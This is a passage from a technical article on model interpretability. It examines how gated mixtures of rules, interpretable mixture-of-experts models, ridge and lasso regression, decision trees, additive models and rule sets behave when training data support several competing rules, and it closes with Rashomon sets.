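| (−3, 5) | 0.047 | 0.993 | 0.023 | 0.003 | −0.236 |

At (−3, 5), *z* has about ten times as much influence as *x*. It also decides the label there, since the mixture outputs 0.88 when *z* is −2 and 0.16 when *z* is 2. Yet at (4, 4), which could be a training point, *z* appears irrelevant. The method that revealed a network's reliance on flower measurements in 2017 would miss the mixture's reliance on *z* if applied at (4, 4).

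The gate's contribution disappears completely only when the rules give the same value; agreeing on the label isn't enough. In the row for (2, 5), both rules give the correct label but with different confidence, so *z* shows up in the gradient and ranks well above *y*. Further from the boundary, at (5, 10), both rules are over 99 percent confident and all the rates of change are tiny, but the output still changes half as fast with *z* as with *x*.

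The weights also remain visible, and only the cause of their shift disappears. At (4, 4), the gradient is about seven times as large for *x* as for *y* when *z* is 2, and about seven times as large for *y* as for *x* when *z* is −2. Someone who compared many explanations could notice this change and look for its cause. They would have to change *z* and another feature together to find it, because changing *z* alone, by any amount, has no effect when the rules' outputs are equal.

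The derivation also assumes that the gate changes smoothly. If a router switches abruptly from one rule to another, its weights are constant on each side of the switch, and ∇*w*ₖ is zero nearly everywhere. The input gradient then describes only the active rule, even in the disagreement region.

### Mixtures that are easy to read

The diagonal boundary is an exception, or close to one, to the 2018 claim by Ross and colleagues that combinations are likely to be harder to understand than their parts, "however complex they are individually". The boundary stays just as simple when the rules output probabilities. The equal-weight average of σ(*x*) and σ(*y*) exceeds one half exactly when σ(*x*) is greater than 1 − σ(*y*). Since 1 − σ(*y*) equals σ(−*y*), this happens when *x* + *y* is positive.

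The diagonal is also an input-dependent mixture if the rules give firm answers. "*x* + *y* is positive" makes the same predictions as "follow whichever coordinate is larger in size", which puts all the weight on *x* at some points and all of it on *y* at others. So whether the weights change with the input depends partly on how the rules are written. Changing weights alone don't make a function complicated, and the shortest description a reader can find and use matters more.

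A combination can even be simpler than its parts. Suppose that one rule is "*x* is positive, but reverse the answer on Tuesdays", and another is the same but with Wednesdays. A gate that uses the Wednesday rule on Tuesdays and the Tuesday rule on Wednesdays produces plain "*x* is positive". The example is contrived, but it shows that the 2018 claim can't be true of every set of rules. Elsewhere in the paper, Ross and colleagues describe a more modest aim of not returning models that "could have been broken down into simpler components". That aim doesn't depend on every combination being hard to read.

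Gates with only a few regions can be readable too. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) prints a complete two-expert model for forecasting electricity use, which fits in a few lines. Each expert is a weighted sum of the three latest readings. The gate computes two scores from those readings and the experts' recent errors, and the higher score determines which expert makes the forecast. Subtracting one score from the other reduces the gate to a single condition with five coefficients, and by far the largest is on the oldest reading.

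This gate also has little effect on the forecast. If the last three readings were equal, one expert would forecast 0.831 times that reading and the other 0.819 times, a difference of about 1.5 percent. A reader who misunderstood the gate would still predict the output well. Misunderstanding a gate leads to larger errors when the rules differ more at the inputs where it switches between them, and on ambiguous data with firm labels, one rule can output 0 where another outputs 1. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that even their readable mixtures may be harder to interpret than a single model, since a person has to work out which expert applies before reading it.

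Some tasks need different rules in different contexts. Al-Shedivat and colleagues predicted whether clusters of households in Uganda were below the poverty line, using satellite images and 65 survey variables. Their gate used only the images, and each rule was a linear model of the survey answers. The gate nearly always chose one of just two of the 16 available models. It chose one more often for urban areas and the other more often for rural areas, and the two models weighted features such as the reliability of the water source quite differently. A reader could summarize this gate as "urban or rural" without losing much.

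The accuracy results offer modest support for using two models. The gated model labeled 81.5 percent of test cases correctly, compared with 75.7 percent for a single linear model of the survey answers. There were only 142 test cases, so the difference is about eight cases. A closely related mixture of experts scored 77.9 percent.

The Ugandan data also differ from an ambiguous dataset in what a gate can learn from them. If one linear model works better in cities and another in the countryside, a gate can learn from the training examples where to use each. In an ambiguous dataset, every rule works on every training example, so the gate can't learn from the examples when to switch. A person could see from a readable gate which rule applies where, but the labels would provide no evidence that the choice was right.

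### When the gate does all the work

Readable rules are of little use if a complicated gate solves the problem before applying them. Elazar and Taylor (2022), in *Implicit Mixture of Interpretable Experts for Global and Local Interpretability*, found this with handwritten digits. Their gate was a convolutional network that sent each image to one of 16 experts, all of them linear functions of the pixels. When the system was trained only for accuracy and small weights, each expert learned to predict a single digit regardless of the image. The gate recognized the digit and then sent the image to an expert that always gave that answer.

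Such experts are about as simple as rules can be, but they don't explain the mixture's predictions. They never all agree on an image, so knowing them places no useful limit on what the mixture predicts. They also aren't the kind of rule that ambiguous data support, since a constant mislabels most of the training set. But the experiment does show that a mixture can be hard to read even when each of its parts is easy to read.

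Elazar and Taylor made the routing readable as well. They gave each expert a linear router and penalized the network's routing decisions when the linear routers could not reproduce them. The experts then specialized in variants of the digits, such as those slanting left or right. The linear routers could also replace the network altogether. This version reached 96.46 percent accuracy on test images with 16 experts, 98.32 percent with 256, and 98.82 percent with 65,536. When the network could generate a different linear function for every image, accuracy was 99.41 percent.

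Even the version with 16 experts is hard to read. Each expert has 784 weights, one per pixel, for each of the ten digits and another 784 for its router, so the model has about 138,000 weights in all. Training pushed many of them towards zero, and a person can view them as pictures, but each prediction blends the eight experts with the highest routing scores. Elazar and Taylor describe a spectrum from models with a few experts, which a person can inspect in full, to models with many, where a person can inspect only the expert behind a particular prediction.

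Al-Shedivat and colleagues found the same failure in their own design. If the context alone can predict the label, the gate may learn to pick one linear model for each class, so that the survey answers or other readable features no longer affect the prediction. They showed this on a small artificial dataset, then added a penalty on model choices that reveal the label. With the penalty, each linear model separated the two classes within its own contexts.

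They also measured how much the readable models contributed without the penalty. Compared with using the context alone, the linear models removed at least 10 to 20 percent of the errors on handwritten digits and 40 to 60 percent on film reviews. Al-Shedivat and colleagues conclude that the explanations are meaningful even then. The figure for film reviews supports this conclusion, but on the digits most of the accuracy may have come from the gate. It is somewhat reassuring that their model became less accurate when they added noise to the readable features, since this would not have happened if it had ignored them. LIME, by contrast, still matched an ordinary network's predictions almost perfectly even when the features were nearly pure noise.

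In the Ugandan case, the researchers checked the gate for this problem directly. They estimated how uncertain the label remained once they knew which of the two linear models the gate had chosen. The estimate was about 77 percent for one model and 72 percent for the other, so they could tell little from the choice of model alone about whether a household cluster was poor.

Requiring a readable gate can make predictions less accurate. Ismail and colleagues predicted sales for the Rossmann shop chain with 20 experts, which were either linear models or soft decision trees (trees whose branches blend into each other). The gate was either a linear model or a neural network. The table shows the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of the errors.

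| Model | Gate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One linear model | none | 1,499 |
| One soft decision tree | none | 1,181 |
| 20 linear experts | linear | 1,299 |
| 20 linear experts | neural network | 671 |
| 20 soft-tree experts | linear | 821 |
| 20 soft-tree experts | neural network | 548 |
| One neural network | none | 458 |

With linear experts, replacing the readable gate with a neural network cut the error almost in half. Most of the improvement over a single linear model therefore came from a gate that nobody could read. But in 27 comparisons on forecasting tasks, including electricity use and climate, the linear gate had or tied for the lowest error 16 times, and the neural gate 14 times.

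A neural gate can also make the experts themselves misleading. Ismail and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which the answer equaled one of three features, depending on the example's group. With a linear gate, each expert put the most weight on the feature for its group. With a neural gate, one expert put the most weight on the wrong feature. The researchers present readable experts as an advantage here because a developer can spot the error by inspecting the weights, but the developer has to know which feature the expert should be using.

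### A new rule for every input

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, take the idea to its limit by having one neural network generate a separate linear model for each input. Its score for an input is

$$s(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{w}(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{x}+w_0(\mathbf{x}),$$

where the network computes both the weights **w** and the constant *w*₀. On 35 classification datasets, its accuracy was not significantly different from that of an ordinary network with a similar architecture. A user who asks why the model flagged a patient gets a list of weights, one for each feature, without having to run a separate explanation method.

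The linear form alone guarantees very little, because any score can be written this way if the network sets all the feature weights to zero and puts the entire answer in *w*₀. The weights get their meaning from staying similar between similar inputs, so that a linear model generated for one patient also works for similar patients. Kadra and colleagues tested this by applying each input's linear model to its nearest neighbours in every class. The linear models labelled 84 percent of the neighbours correctly when there were ten from each class, and 77 percent when there were 100 or 200.

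The product rule shows what these weights leave out. The gradient of the score is

$$\nabla s=\mathbf{w}(\mathbf{x})+\sum_m x_m\nabla w_m(\mathbf{x})+\nabla w_0(\mathbf{x}),$$

where *m* runs over the features. The explanation gives **w** and omits the other terms, which describe how the linear model itself changes with the input. Kadra and colleagues measure a feature's importance by the effect of setting it to zero while keeping the weights fixed. In the real network, setting a feature to zero would also change the weights. Their measure is therefore accurate for the linear model on display but may not be for the network that generated it.

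Al-Shedivat and colleagues avoid this problem when they keep the gate's inputs separate from the features in the linear models. In the Ugandan task, changing a survey answer can't change the weights, because the weights depend only on the satellite image. The separation isn't always available, and for one of their medical datasets they used the same 50 variables for the gate and the readable models.

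Work on that medical model nevertheless produced one of the better arguments for reading weights one case at a time. The model generated separate weights for each week of a patient's predicted survival. When the researchers charted those weights, they found that one variable leaked the answer by recording whether the patient had died in hospital, and they removed it. They didn't need to understand the gate to catch this mistake, because the suspicious variable stood out in individual explanations.

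Summaries over many inputs show which features matter and how often, but not when a feature's role changes. Kadra and colleagues rank features by their average importance across a dataset, and in a task about edible mushrooms their model correctly ranked odor first. Al-Shedivat and colleagues plotted how often each topic in a film review received a positive, negative or neutral weight, and found that genre hardly mattered. To predict the classifier's response to an unfamiliar input, someone would need to know when those roles change, so they would still need the gate.

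### What studies with people have measured

Ismail and colleagues tested their mixture's explanations on 15 participants, who gave 77 responses. Each participant saw an input and an explanation and had to say whether a change to the input would raise the sales forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged. They were right 69 percent of the time with the mixture's explanations and 42 percent with those from SHAP, a popular method that assigns each feature a share of a prediction. Guessing would give about 33 percent. Participants chose the mixture's explanation as the one they trusted in 87 percent of cases.

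This suggests that one expert from a mixture can be easier to use than a SHAP explanation of a neural network, but it doesn't show that people can read the mixture. The gate had already chosen one of the 20 experts, and participants saw that expert's weights, so they didn't have to work out which expert applied. An expert's weights also predict the effect of changing an input only if the changed input still goes to the same expert. The study was small, and it compared explanations of two different models.

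Kadra and colleagues compared nine explanation methods, including their own, without human participants. They scored the methods with five automatic measures on three artificial datasets, and theirs tied for the most first places. One of the measures, faithfulness, is how well the stated importance of features matches their effect on the model. On a nonlinear dataset, their method scored 0.62 on faithfulness, compared with 0.97 for a version of SHAP. Measures like these can show whether an explanation is accurate, but not whether a person can use it.

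*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) tested how an explanation's size, the number of new concepts it introduces and its repetition of terms affect how hard it is to use. People used explanations to work out a system's response, to verify a suggested response, and to decide whether a change to the input would make that response wrong. The effects were consistent across tasks, measures and subject areas. An input-dependent mixture usually has more of all three properties, because it is longer than a single rule, its contexts are new concepts, and the same feature may appear both in the gate and in several rules. The study is therefore a reason to expect that people will find mixtures harder, though it didn't test them directly.

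In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger set of experiments, with 3,800 participants. They varied the number of features and whether participants could see how the model worked, but kept the predictions the same. Participants were better at predicting the output of a visible model with few features. This indirectly supports preferring a single rule, since a mixture uses every feature that its gate or any of its active rules uses.

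In the same experiments, however, participants who could see the model's workings were no better at following it when this would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that these participants had too much information to take in. When training data is ambiguous, a single readable rule may be the wrong one, and a person might predict its output perfectly but still not notice when it is wrong.

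None of these three studies compared a mixture with the rules that make it up, a comparison Ross and colleagues left to future work. A direct test would train people on a single rule, a fixed-weight mixture or an input-dependent mixture, all equally accurate on the training data, and then ask them to predict labels in the disagreement region. It would also have to vary the number of regions in the gate, because a mixture with two regions could give very different results from one with two thousand.

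## What linear models and decision trees learn from ambiguous data

People who need to understand a model often choose a transparent model class, whose models they can read directly. Examples are linear models with few features, short decision trees and lists of if-then rules. In 2018, Ross and colleagues warned that when several simple rules fit the training data, standard methods tend to combine them "regardless of the choice of model class". Small worked examples show that this is true of some transparent models but not others, and that the outcome can depend on details as minor as the units of measurement.

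### How a penalty divides weight between identical features

Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are equal in every training example, and a linear model fits the data best when their coefficients add up to 2. The coefficients (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (7, −5) then all give the same predictions on the training data, so they have the same loss. But most linear models also have a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of their squares, and the lasso penalizes the sum of their absolute values.

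| Coefficients | Ridge penalty | Lasso penalty | Score when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 2 | −2 |

Ridge splits the weight equally, for the same reason that the diagonal boundary had the largest margin on the quadrant data. In practice the penalty would also pull the total slightly below 2, but the split would stay equal. The result is a fixed-weight mixture that scores zero on the new input in the last column, where the two features conflict.

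The split becomes harder to notice as the number of copies grows. With 100 identical features, ridge gives each a coefficient of 0.02. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, notes that many small but non-zero ridge coefficients can be difficult to interpret. Here they would also be misleading, because each feature would look negligible even though together they determine the prediction.

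The lasso penalty is 2 for every split in the table, so the lasso does not favor a single feature here, even though it is known for setting coefficients to zero. The split depends on the algorithm that computes the solution. A program that starts with both coefficients at zero and adjusts one at a time will give all the weight to the feature it reaches first, so the order of the columns in a spreadsheet could determine which rule the model follows.

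Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, gives an example with five observations and ten features in which two algorithms returned different solutions to the same lasso problem. One solution used four features, with coefficients of −0.893, 0.620, 0.375 and 0.497. The other used only the first three, with coefficients of −0.893, 0.869 and 0.624, so whether the fourth feature appeared important depended on the algorithm. Tibshirani proves that all solutions to a given lasso problem make the same predictions on the training data and have the same total penalty, and that no two of them give a feature opposite signs. By contrast, when there are more features than observations, regression without a penalty always has at least one feature whose coefficient is positive in one solution and negative in another.

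Exact ties like these occur only when features are identical or otherwise specially related. Tibshirani shows that the lasso solution is unique with probability one if the features come from a continuous distribution. But a unique solution can still be an arbitrary choice between rules. Suppose that *x*₂ is always 1.1 times *x*₁ in training, perhaps because someone recorded it in a different unit. Fitting the data now requires *a* + 1.1*b* = 2, where *a* and *b* are the coefficients. The lasso puts all the weight on *x*₂, because a coefficient of 1.82 there has the same effect as a coefficient of 2 on *x*₁. If the factor were 0.9, it would put all the weight on *x*₁. Ridge still uses both features, with coefficients of about 0.90 and 1.00. Rescaling the features to a common range makes them identical again and restores the tie.

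Near-ties seem to be common in real data. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (2017) reports several solutions on almost all of its datasets. Their accuracy on held-out data was nearly the same, with a typical spread of about 1 percent of the average. Datasets with more lasso solutions also tended to have more solutions under a second algorithm that works quite differently, which suggests that the number of solutions depends mostly on the data. These results show that different sets of features can predict about equally well, but not that each solution is a rule a person would recognize.

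### Trees that apply different rules in different branches

A decision tree predicts by applying a series of tests, each usually on one feature, so it can express an input-dependent mixture very plainly. In the quadrant data, "*x* is positive" and "*y* is positive" both fit. If we add an irrelevant third feature, *z*, a tree could first test whether *z* is positive, then test *x* if it is and *y* if it isn't. This tree classifies all the training data correctly. The test on *z* is the gate, and a reader can easily see from the three tests which rule applies where. If new inputs are spread evenly and *z* is positive half the time, the tree's predictions match each rule's on 75 percent of them, the same as the diagonal boundary's.

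The usual algorithm for growing a tree would not produce this one. It greedily picks the question that best separates the classes now, without considering what later questions could achieve. On the quadrant data, asking about *z* leaves both groups as mixed as before, while asking about *x* or *y* separates the classes completely. The algorithm picks *x* or *y*, depending on how it breaks ties, and stops. The resulting tree uses only one rule, whereas ridge and the networks in Ross's experiments learned a blend of the two rules. So the 2018 claim doesn't hold for every model class on every ambiguous dataset.

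Greedy growing is less reliable when each rule takes several questions to express. Suppose that rule A labels a patient ill if scan A is high, or if scan A is medium and blood test A is positive. Rule B has the same form but uses scan B and blood test B. Each rule has six possible combinations of results, so the pair has 36, and the rules agree on 18 of them. Suppose also that the training data contains one patient for each of those 18 combinations, nine ill and nine healthy.

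A tree needs three questions to express rule A alone. The greedy algorithm might also begin with scan A, since asking whether it is high identifies six ill patients at once. (Three other opening questions are equally good.) That leaves three ill patients and nine healthy ones. The table shows some options for the next question. Impurity is the chance that two patients drawn with replacement from the same group have different labels, averaged over the groups and weighted by their size.

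| Next question | If yes | If no | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is scan B high? | 2 ill, 0 healthy | 1 ill, 9 healthy | 0.15 |
| Is scan A low? | 0 ill, 6 healthy | 3 ill, 3 healthy | 0.25 |
| Is blood test A positive? | 3 ill, 3 healthy | 0 ill, 6 healthy | 0.25 |

The algorithm switches to scan B because the first question has already picked out the patients who are easy to diagnose with rule A, and most of those who remain are easy to diagnose with rule B. After two more questions, the tree classifies every training example correctly. One version of the tree labels a patient ill if rule A does or if scan B is high. It agrees with rule A on 30 of the 36 combinations and with rule B on 24.

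So the greedy algorithm returns a mixed tree with four questions, although a pure tree with three would fit the data just as well. Limiting the algorithm to three questions doesn't help, because its tree still uses both scans and now mislabels one of the 18 patients. A program that compared whole trees would find the pure tree.

Rules with several conditions don't always lead to mixing. If each rule classifies a patient as ill when at least two of its three tests are positive, and the training data again contain every combination on which the rules agree, the greedy algorithm keeps using tests from whichever rule it starts with. After it splits on one test, another test from the same rule separates the remaining patients better than any test from the other rule. It isn't obvious in advance which forms of rule lead to mixing.

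A random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, can mix rules even when each tree uses only one. Each tree is trained on a different sample of the data and is often restricted to some of the features. On the quadrant data, some trees would use *x* and others *y*. Where the two rules disagree, the forest's label would depend on which group of trees happened to be larger.

### The eight-dimensional experiment

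The main evidence that transparent models mix rules comes from an experiment in the 2018 paper. Ross and colleagues created inputs with eight features, each ranging from −20 to 20, and four rules, each using its own pair of features. All the training data came from the region where the four rules give the same label. If each rule divides its inputs evenly, that region is one eighth of the whole. They trained four kinds of model and measured how well each matched each rule. They also trained neural networks, which mixed the rules too.

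| Accuracy on | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rule 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Rule 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Rule 3 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Rule 4 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, and a support vector machine fits the boundary, possibly curved, that has the largest margin. Of the four, people usually count only logistic regression and small decision trees as transparent.

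None of the models learned just one of the rules. A model that followed a single rule would score close to 1.00 on that rule and about 0.50 on the others, but the highest score in the table is 0.77. Poor coverage of the rules in the training data can't explain the low scores. For any values of rule 2's two features, there are values of the other six that make all four rules agree, so every part of rule 2 can appear in training. A tree that used only those two features and labeled all the training data correctly would have matched rule 2 nearly everywhere. The trained tree did not, so other features must have decided many of its labels.

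The scores allow a rough estimate of how often the tree used each rule. If the tree applied exactly one rule to each input, and the rules are independent and balanced, then applying a rule to a share *s* of the inputs would give a score of 0.5 + *s*/2 on that rule. By this estimate, the tree applied rule 2 to 54 percent of inputs, rules 1 and 4 to 14 percent each, and rule 3 to 8 percent. The shares add up to 90 percent rather than 100, so the assumptions can't be exactly right, but they suggest that the tree mainly used rule 2 and used the other three much less.

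Ross and colleagues overstate the results when they describe them as dense combinations of "almost all" the rules. Guessing would score 0.50, and logistic regression and the random forest did no better than that on rule 4. The support vector machine did slightly worse than guessing on rule 1. Several other scores are only a few points above 0.50, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs or margins of error for them. It is safer to say that logistic regression and the random forest combined two or three rules, and that the decision tree relied mostly on one.

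A score near 0.50 can also mean that the model could not express the rule. For instance, the rule "*xy* is positive" puts opposite quadrants in the same class, and a straight line through the centre gets only half of the plane right. A logistic regression could still do well in training by using the other rules. Greedy trees also struggle with such a rule, because neither feature predicts the class by itself. If rule 4 had a shape like that, it would explain why the linear and tree-based models made little use of it while the support vector machine matched it best. The paper plots the four boundaries but doesn't give their formulas, so this is only a possible explanation.

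The experiment also doesn't show why the transparent models mixed rules. Logistic regression programs often include a ridge penalty by default, which would spread the weight, but Ross and colleagues don't state their settings. They also report no results for a lasso penalty or for a tree limited to a few questions, the versions that someone who wanted a readable model would be most likely to choose. In their 2019 follow-up, they used neural networks and didn't retest the other model classes. The experimental evidence on linear models and trees in these papers therefore comes from one constructed dataset.

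### Additive models and curves that cancel out

Additive models are a popular compromise between linear models and neural networks. Their score is a constant plus one term for each feature,

$$s(\mathbf{x})=c+\sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

where *c* is the constant and each *f*ᵢ is a curve, called a shape function, that depends on one feature. A user can plot the curves and read off each feature's contribution to the score. In neural additive models, a small neural network computes each curve.

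The trouble with identical features is worse here than in a linear model, because curves have more freedom than coefficients. Suppose that *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal in training and the best score is 2*x*₁. The model could learn the curves *x*₁ and *x*₂, which share the effect equally. But it could also learn

$$f_1(x_1)=x_1+5x_1^2,\qquad f_2(x_2)=x_2-5x_2^2.$$

When both features equal 1, the contributions are 6 and −4, which add up to the correct score of 2. Someone looking at the plots would conclude that each feature has a strong, sharply curved effect and that the two effects partly oppose each other, but nothing in the data supports this. If the features later differed, with *x*₁ at 1 and *x*₂ at 0, the score would be 6.

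Statisticians call this kind of redundancy concurvity. It occurs when a curve of one feature can be reproduced by a combination of curves of the others, even if the features have no linear relationship. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken et al., 2023) gives an example where one feature is a random number and the other is its absolute value. The two features have zero correlation, but a neural additive model learned curves for them whose outputs had a correlation of 0.92. Checking only for correlated features would have missed the problem.

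*The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) illustrates the consequence with housing data in which a district's average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. The data determine the sum of the two features' curves well, but not the separate curves. Adding something to one curve and subtracting its best estimate from the other barely changes the predictions wherever the two features vary together. According to *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the part that moves between the curves this way has no causal or associational meaning and is an artifact of using such flexible functions.

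Even well-behaved curves can give a false impression of which features matter. In one experiment from *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025), a model received a feature together with its negated copy. It learned nearly identical curves for both, and the importance of the pair was roughly the sum of their individual importances. Ranking the features one at a time would have underrated the information they share. In another test, a model received a feature and a slightly shifted copy that carried conflicting signals, and it learned curves that were close to inverses of each other.

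Siems and colleagues also found cancellation in real data. They trained neural additive models from 60 random starting points to predict house prices in California. The contributions of two features, the number of households and the population, largely cancelled each other out. The importance of correlated features also varied considerably between starting points, but the importance of median income, which was mostly uncorrelated with the other features, was stable.

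Their remedy is to penalize correlation between the curves' outputs. On the California data, the penalty cut the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the prediction error by about 10 percent. The two contributions that had cancelled each other both became small. With two identical features, an ordinary additive model used both, while a model with the penalty largely ignored one of them.

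The penalty thus replaces a mixture with a single rule, but it provides no information about which rule is correct. Siems and colleagues acknowledge that with identical features there is "no natural preference". Similarly, in the penalized California models, latitude and longitude were each important in some training runs and unimportant in others. The two are correlated because the state runs from north-west to south-east. When only one of two features affected the outcome and their correlation was 0.9 rather than 1, the data contained some evidence of which feature mattered, and the penalized model was more likely to pick the right one.

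Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argue that a single stable solution can give users false confidence. They use an artificial dataset in which three of seven features (1, 5 and 6) directly affect the outcome, and feature 5 is almost exactly the square of feature 3. A model that used the correct three features had a typical test error of 0.528, and one that used feature 3 in place of feature 5 had an error of 0.539. Each model's error varied by about 0.01 across five training runs, so the difference between them is hardly noticeable. Yet someone planning to change feature 5 would draw very different conclusions from the second model.

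They also show that removing correlation doesn't always separate the effects. In one of their examples, the outcome depends on the smaller of two strongly correlated features. As they strengthened the penalty, the linear correlation between the curves fell, but the curves still depended on each other nonlinearly. This example is harder than the others because no additive model can represent a minimum exactly, so some distortion was unavoidable. Even so, Zhang and colleagues make a good case for their main conclusion that someone who knows the subject has to choose between the sets of features. Siems and colleagues' penalty is still useful for removing curves that cancel each other out, since those curves mislead readers whichever rule is right.

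### Rule sets that conflict only on new inputs

A rule set is a collection of if-then rules, such as "if *x* is positive, the label is 1", plus a default label for inputs that no rule covers. In *Diverse Rule Sets*, Zhang attributes much of the overlap between rules to sequential covering, a common training method. It learns one rule at a time from the examples that earlier rules don't cover, but ignores how much the new rule overlaps the earlier ones.

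Zhang's alternative rewards a rule set for the quality of its rules and for the differences between the groups of training records they cover. The difference between two rules is the number of records that exactly one of them covers, divided by the number that at least one covers. On the quadrant data, "if *x* is positive, then 1" and "if *y* is positive, then 1" cover exactly the same records, so the difference between them is zero, which discourages including both.

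But when the data are ambiguous, how the rules behave outside the training data matters more than whether they overlap on it. Consider a set of two rules, "if *x* is positive, then 1" and "if *y* is negative, then 0". On the quadrant data, both rules are always correct, and they cover every record without overlapping. By Zhang's measure, the set is as good as one that uses *x* in both rules. At the point (5, −3), however, both rules apply and give different labels, so the model's output depends on which rule takes priority. Neither rule applies at (−3, 5), so the model gives the default label.

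| Rule with priority | Default label 1 | Default label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "If *x* is positive, then 1" | "*x* or *y* is positive" | "*x* is positive" |
| "If *y* is negative, then 0" | "*y* is positive" | "*x* and *y* are both positive" |

The same two rules can therefore produce four classifiers, two pure and two mixtures. Zhang's suggestion to give priority to the more accurate rule doesn't settle the order here, because both rules are perfectly accurate. A developer might choose the order and the default label without much thought, since neither affects how any training record is classified.

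Decision trees avoid this problem because every input follows exactly one path to one label. But Zhang points out that the paths must fit together into a tree and cover every possible input. On ambiguous data, a tree therefore always gives a definite label in the disagreement region, even though no training example supports it. A rule set can leave that region uncovered, so a developer could refer those cases to a person.

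### What a reader can learn from a transparent model

A transparent model makes a mixture of rules visible. Anyone reading the tree that uses both scans can see that both affect the diagnosis and work out that a high result on scan B is always enough for the label "ill". A doctor who knew that scan B often gives false alarms could object before anyone used the tree. With a neural network trained on the same 18 patients, someone would have to discover that it used both scans and then work out how it combined them.

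The doctor's objection relies on knowledge that isn't in the model or its training data. The same was true of the objection to the pneumonia model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. As Ross recounts, researchers noticed the dangerous rule because they could read it, and they avoided the danger by not using the neural network at all. But they could tell the rule was wrong only because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients.

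Transparency is less helpful when the model uses only one rule. A lasso model that puts all its weight on *x*₂ looks simple and unambiguous, and nothing in it shows that *x*₁ would have worked equally well. The same is true of a tree that splits only on *x*. A mixed model at least shows the reader that several features may be equally predictive.

Finding out whether another rule would fit requires looking beyond the fitted model. One simple test is to remove the feature the model relies on and retrain it. If accuracy stays the same, the data support at least one other rule. For the lasso, Tibshirani provides a more systematic method, which calculates the lowest and highest value each coefficient takes among all the solutions. If two identical features have a total weight of 2, each coefficient ranges from 0 to 2, so the model can drop either feature but not both.

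## Counting the good models, and whether a simple one is among them

Tibshirani's method gives the range of one coefficient across all the best lasso models. Other researchers study the whole Rashomon set, meaning every model that fits the data about as well as the best one. The name comes from "Rashomon effect", a term the statistician Leo Breiman coined in 2001 for problems with many accurate but different models. He took it from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) says Breiman meant the effect as a warning against drawing conclusions from a single model's explanation.

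Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set formally. Take a class of models *F* and a training set, and write *L̂*(*f*) for the average loss of model *f* on that training set. If *f̂* is the model with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set for a tolerance θ is

$$\{f\in F:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}.$$

The set therefore depends on the data, the class and the tolerance. Semenova and colleagues also define the Rashomon ratio, the share of the class that is in the set.

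### A small Rashomon set worked out by hand

Suppose ten patients have each taken two tests, scored in whole numbers from 1 to 10.

| Patient | Test A | Test B | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | healthy |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | healthy |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | healthy |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | healthy |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | healthy |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | ill |
| 7 | 7 | 10 | ill |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | ill |
| 9 | 9 | 7 | ill |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | ill |

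Let the class contain every rule of the form "ill if the score on this test is at least *c*", with *c* running from 2 to 10. That makes nine rules for each test and 18 in all. The loss is the share of patients a rule gets wrong. Both tests happen to give the same number of mistakes at each cutoff:

| Cutoff *c* | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

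With a tolerance of 0, the Rashomon set has two members, "A is at least 6" and "B is at least 6", and the ratio is 2/18, or 11 percent. A tolerance of 0.1 allows one mistake. The set then has six members, with cutoffs of 5, 6 and 7 on either test, and the ratio is 33 percent. The six rules amount to only two different ideas about the disease, so the size of a Rashomon set can exaggerate how many explanations the data support. (Ross and colleagues' count of locally independent models is an attempt to leave out such near-duplicates.)

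The two perfect rules disagree on 50 of the 100 possible pairs of scores, so this dataset is ambiguous. It becomes more ambiguous if the class also includes the 162 rules that join two cutoffs with "and" or "or", such as "A is at least 6, or B is at least 9". Of these, 25 label all ten patients correctly, which raises the Rashomon ratio at zero tolerance to 27/180, or 15 percent. Now 25 of the 27 perfect rules use both tests.

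### The case that many good models are good news

Ross and colleagues treated competing rules as a threat to interpretability. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that such rules bring much more benefit than harm, at least for tabular data with noisy outcomes. If many models predict about equally well, some may be simple, fair or consistent with what experts know, and a user can pick one of those without losing accuracy.

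The theory behind this comes mainly from *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova and colleagues, 2019; published under this title in 2022). The paper compares a complex class of models with a simpler class inside it. For example, the complex class might contain all linear models and the simpler one only those with a few whole-number coefficients. If good models make up a large part of the complex class, and the simple models are well spread through it, then some simple models are probably good.

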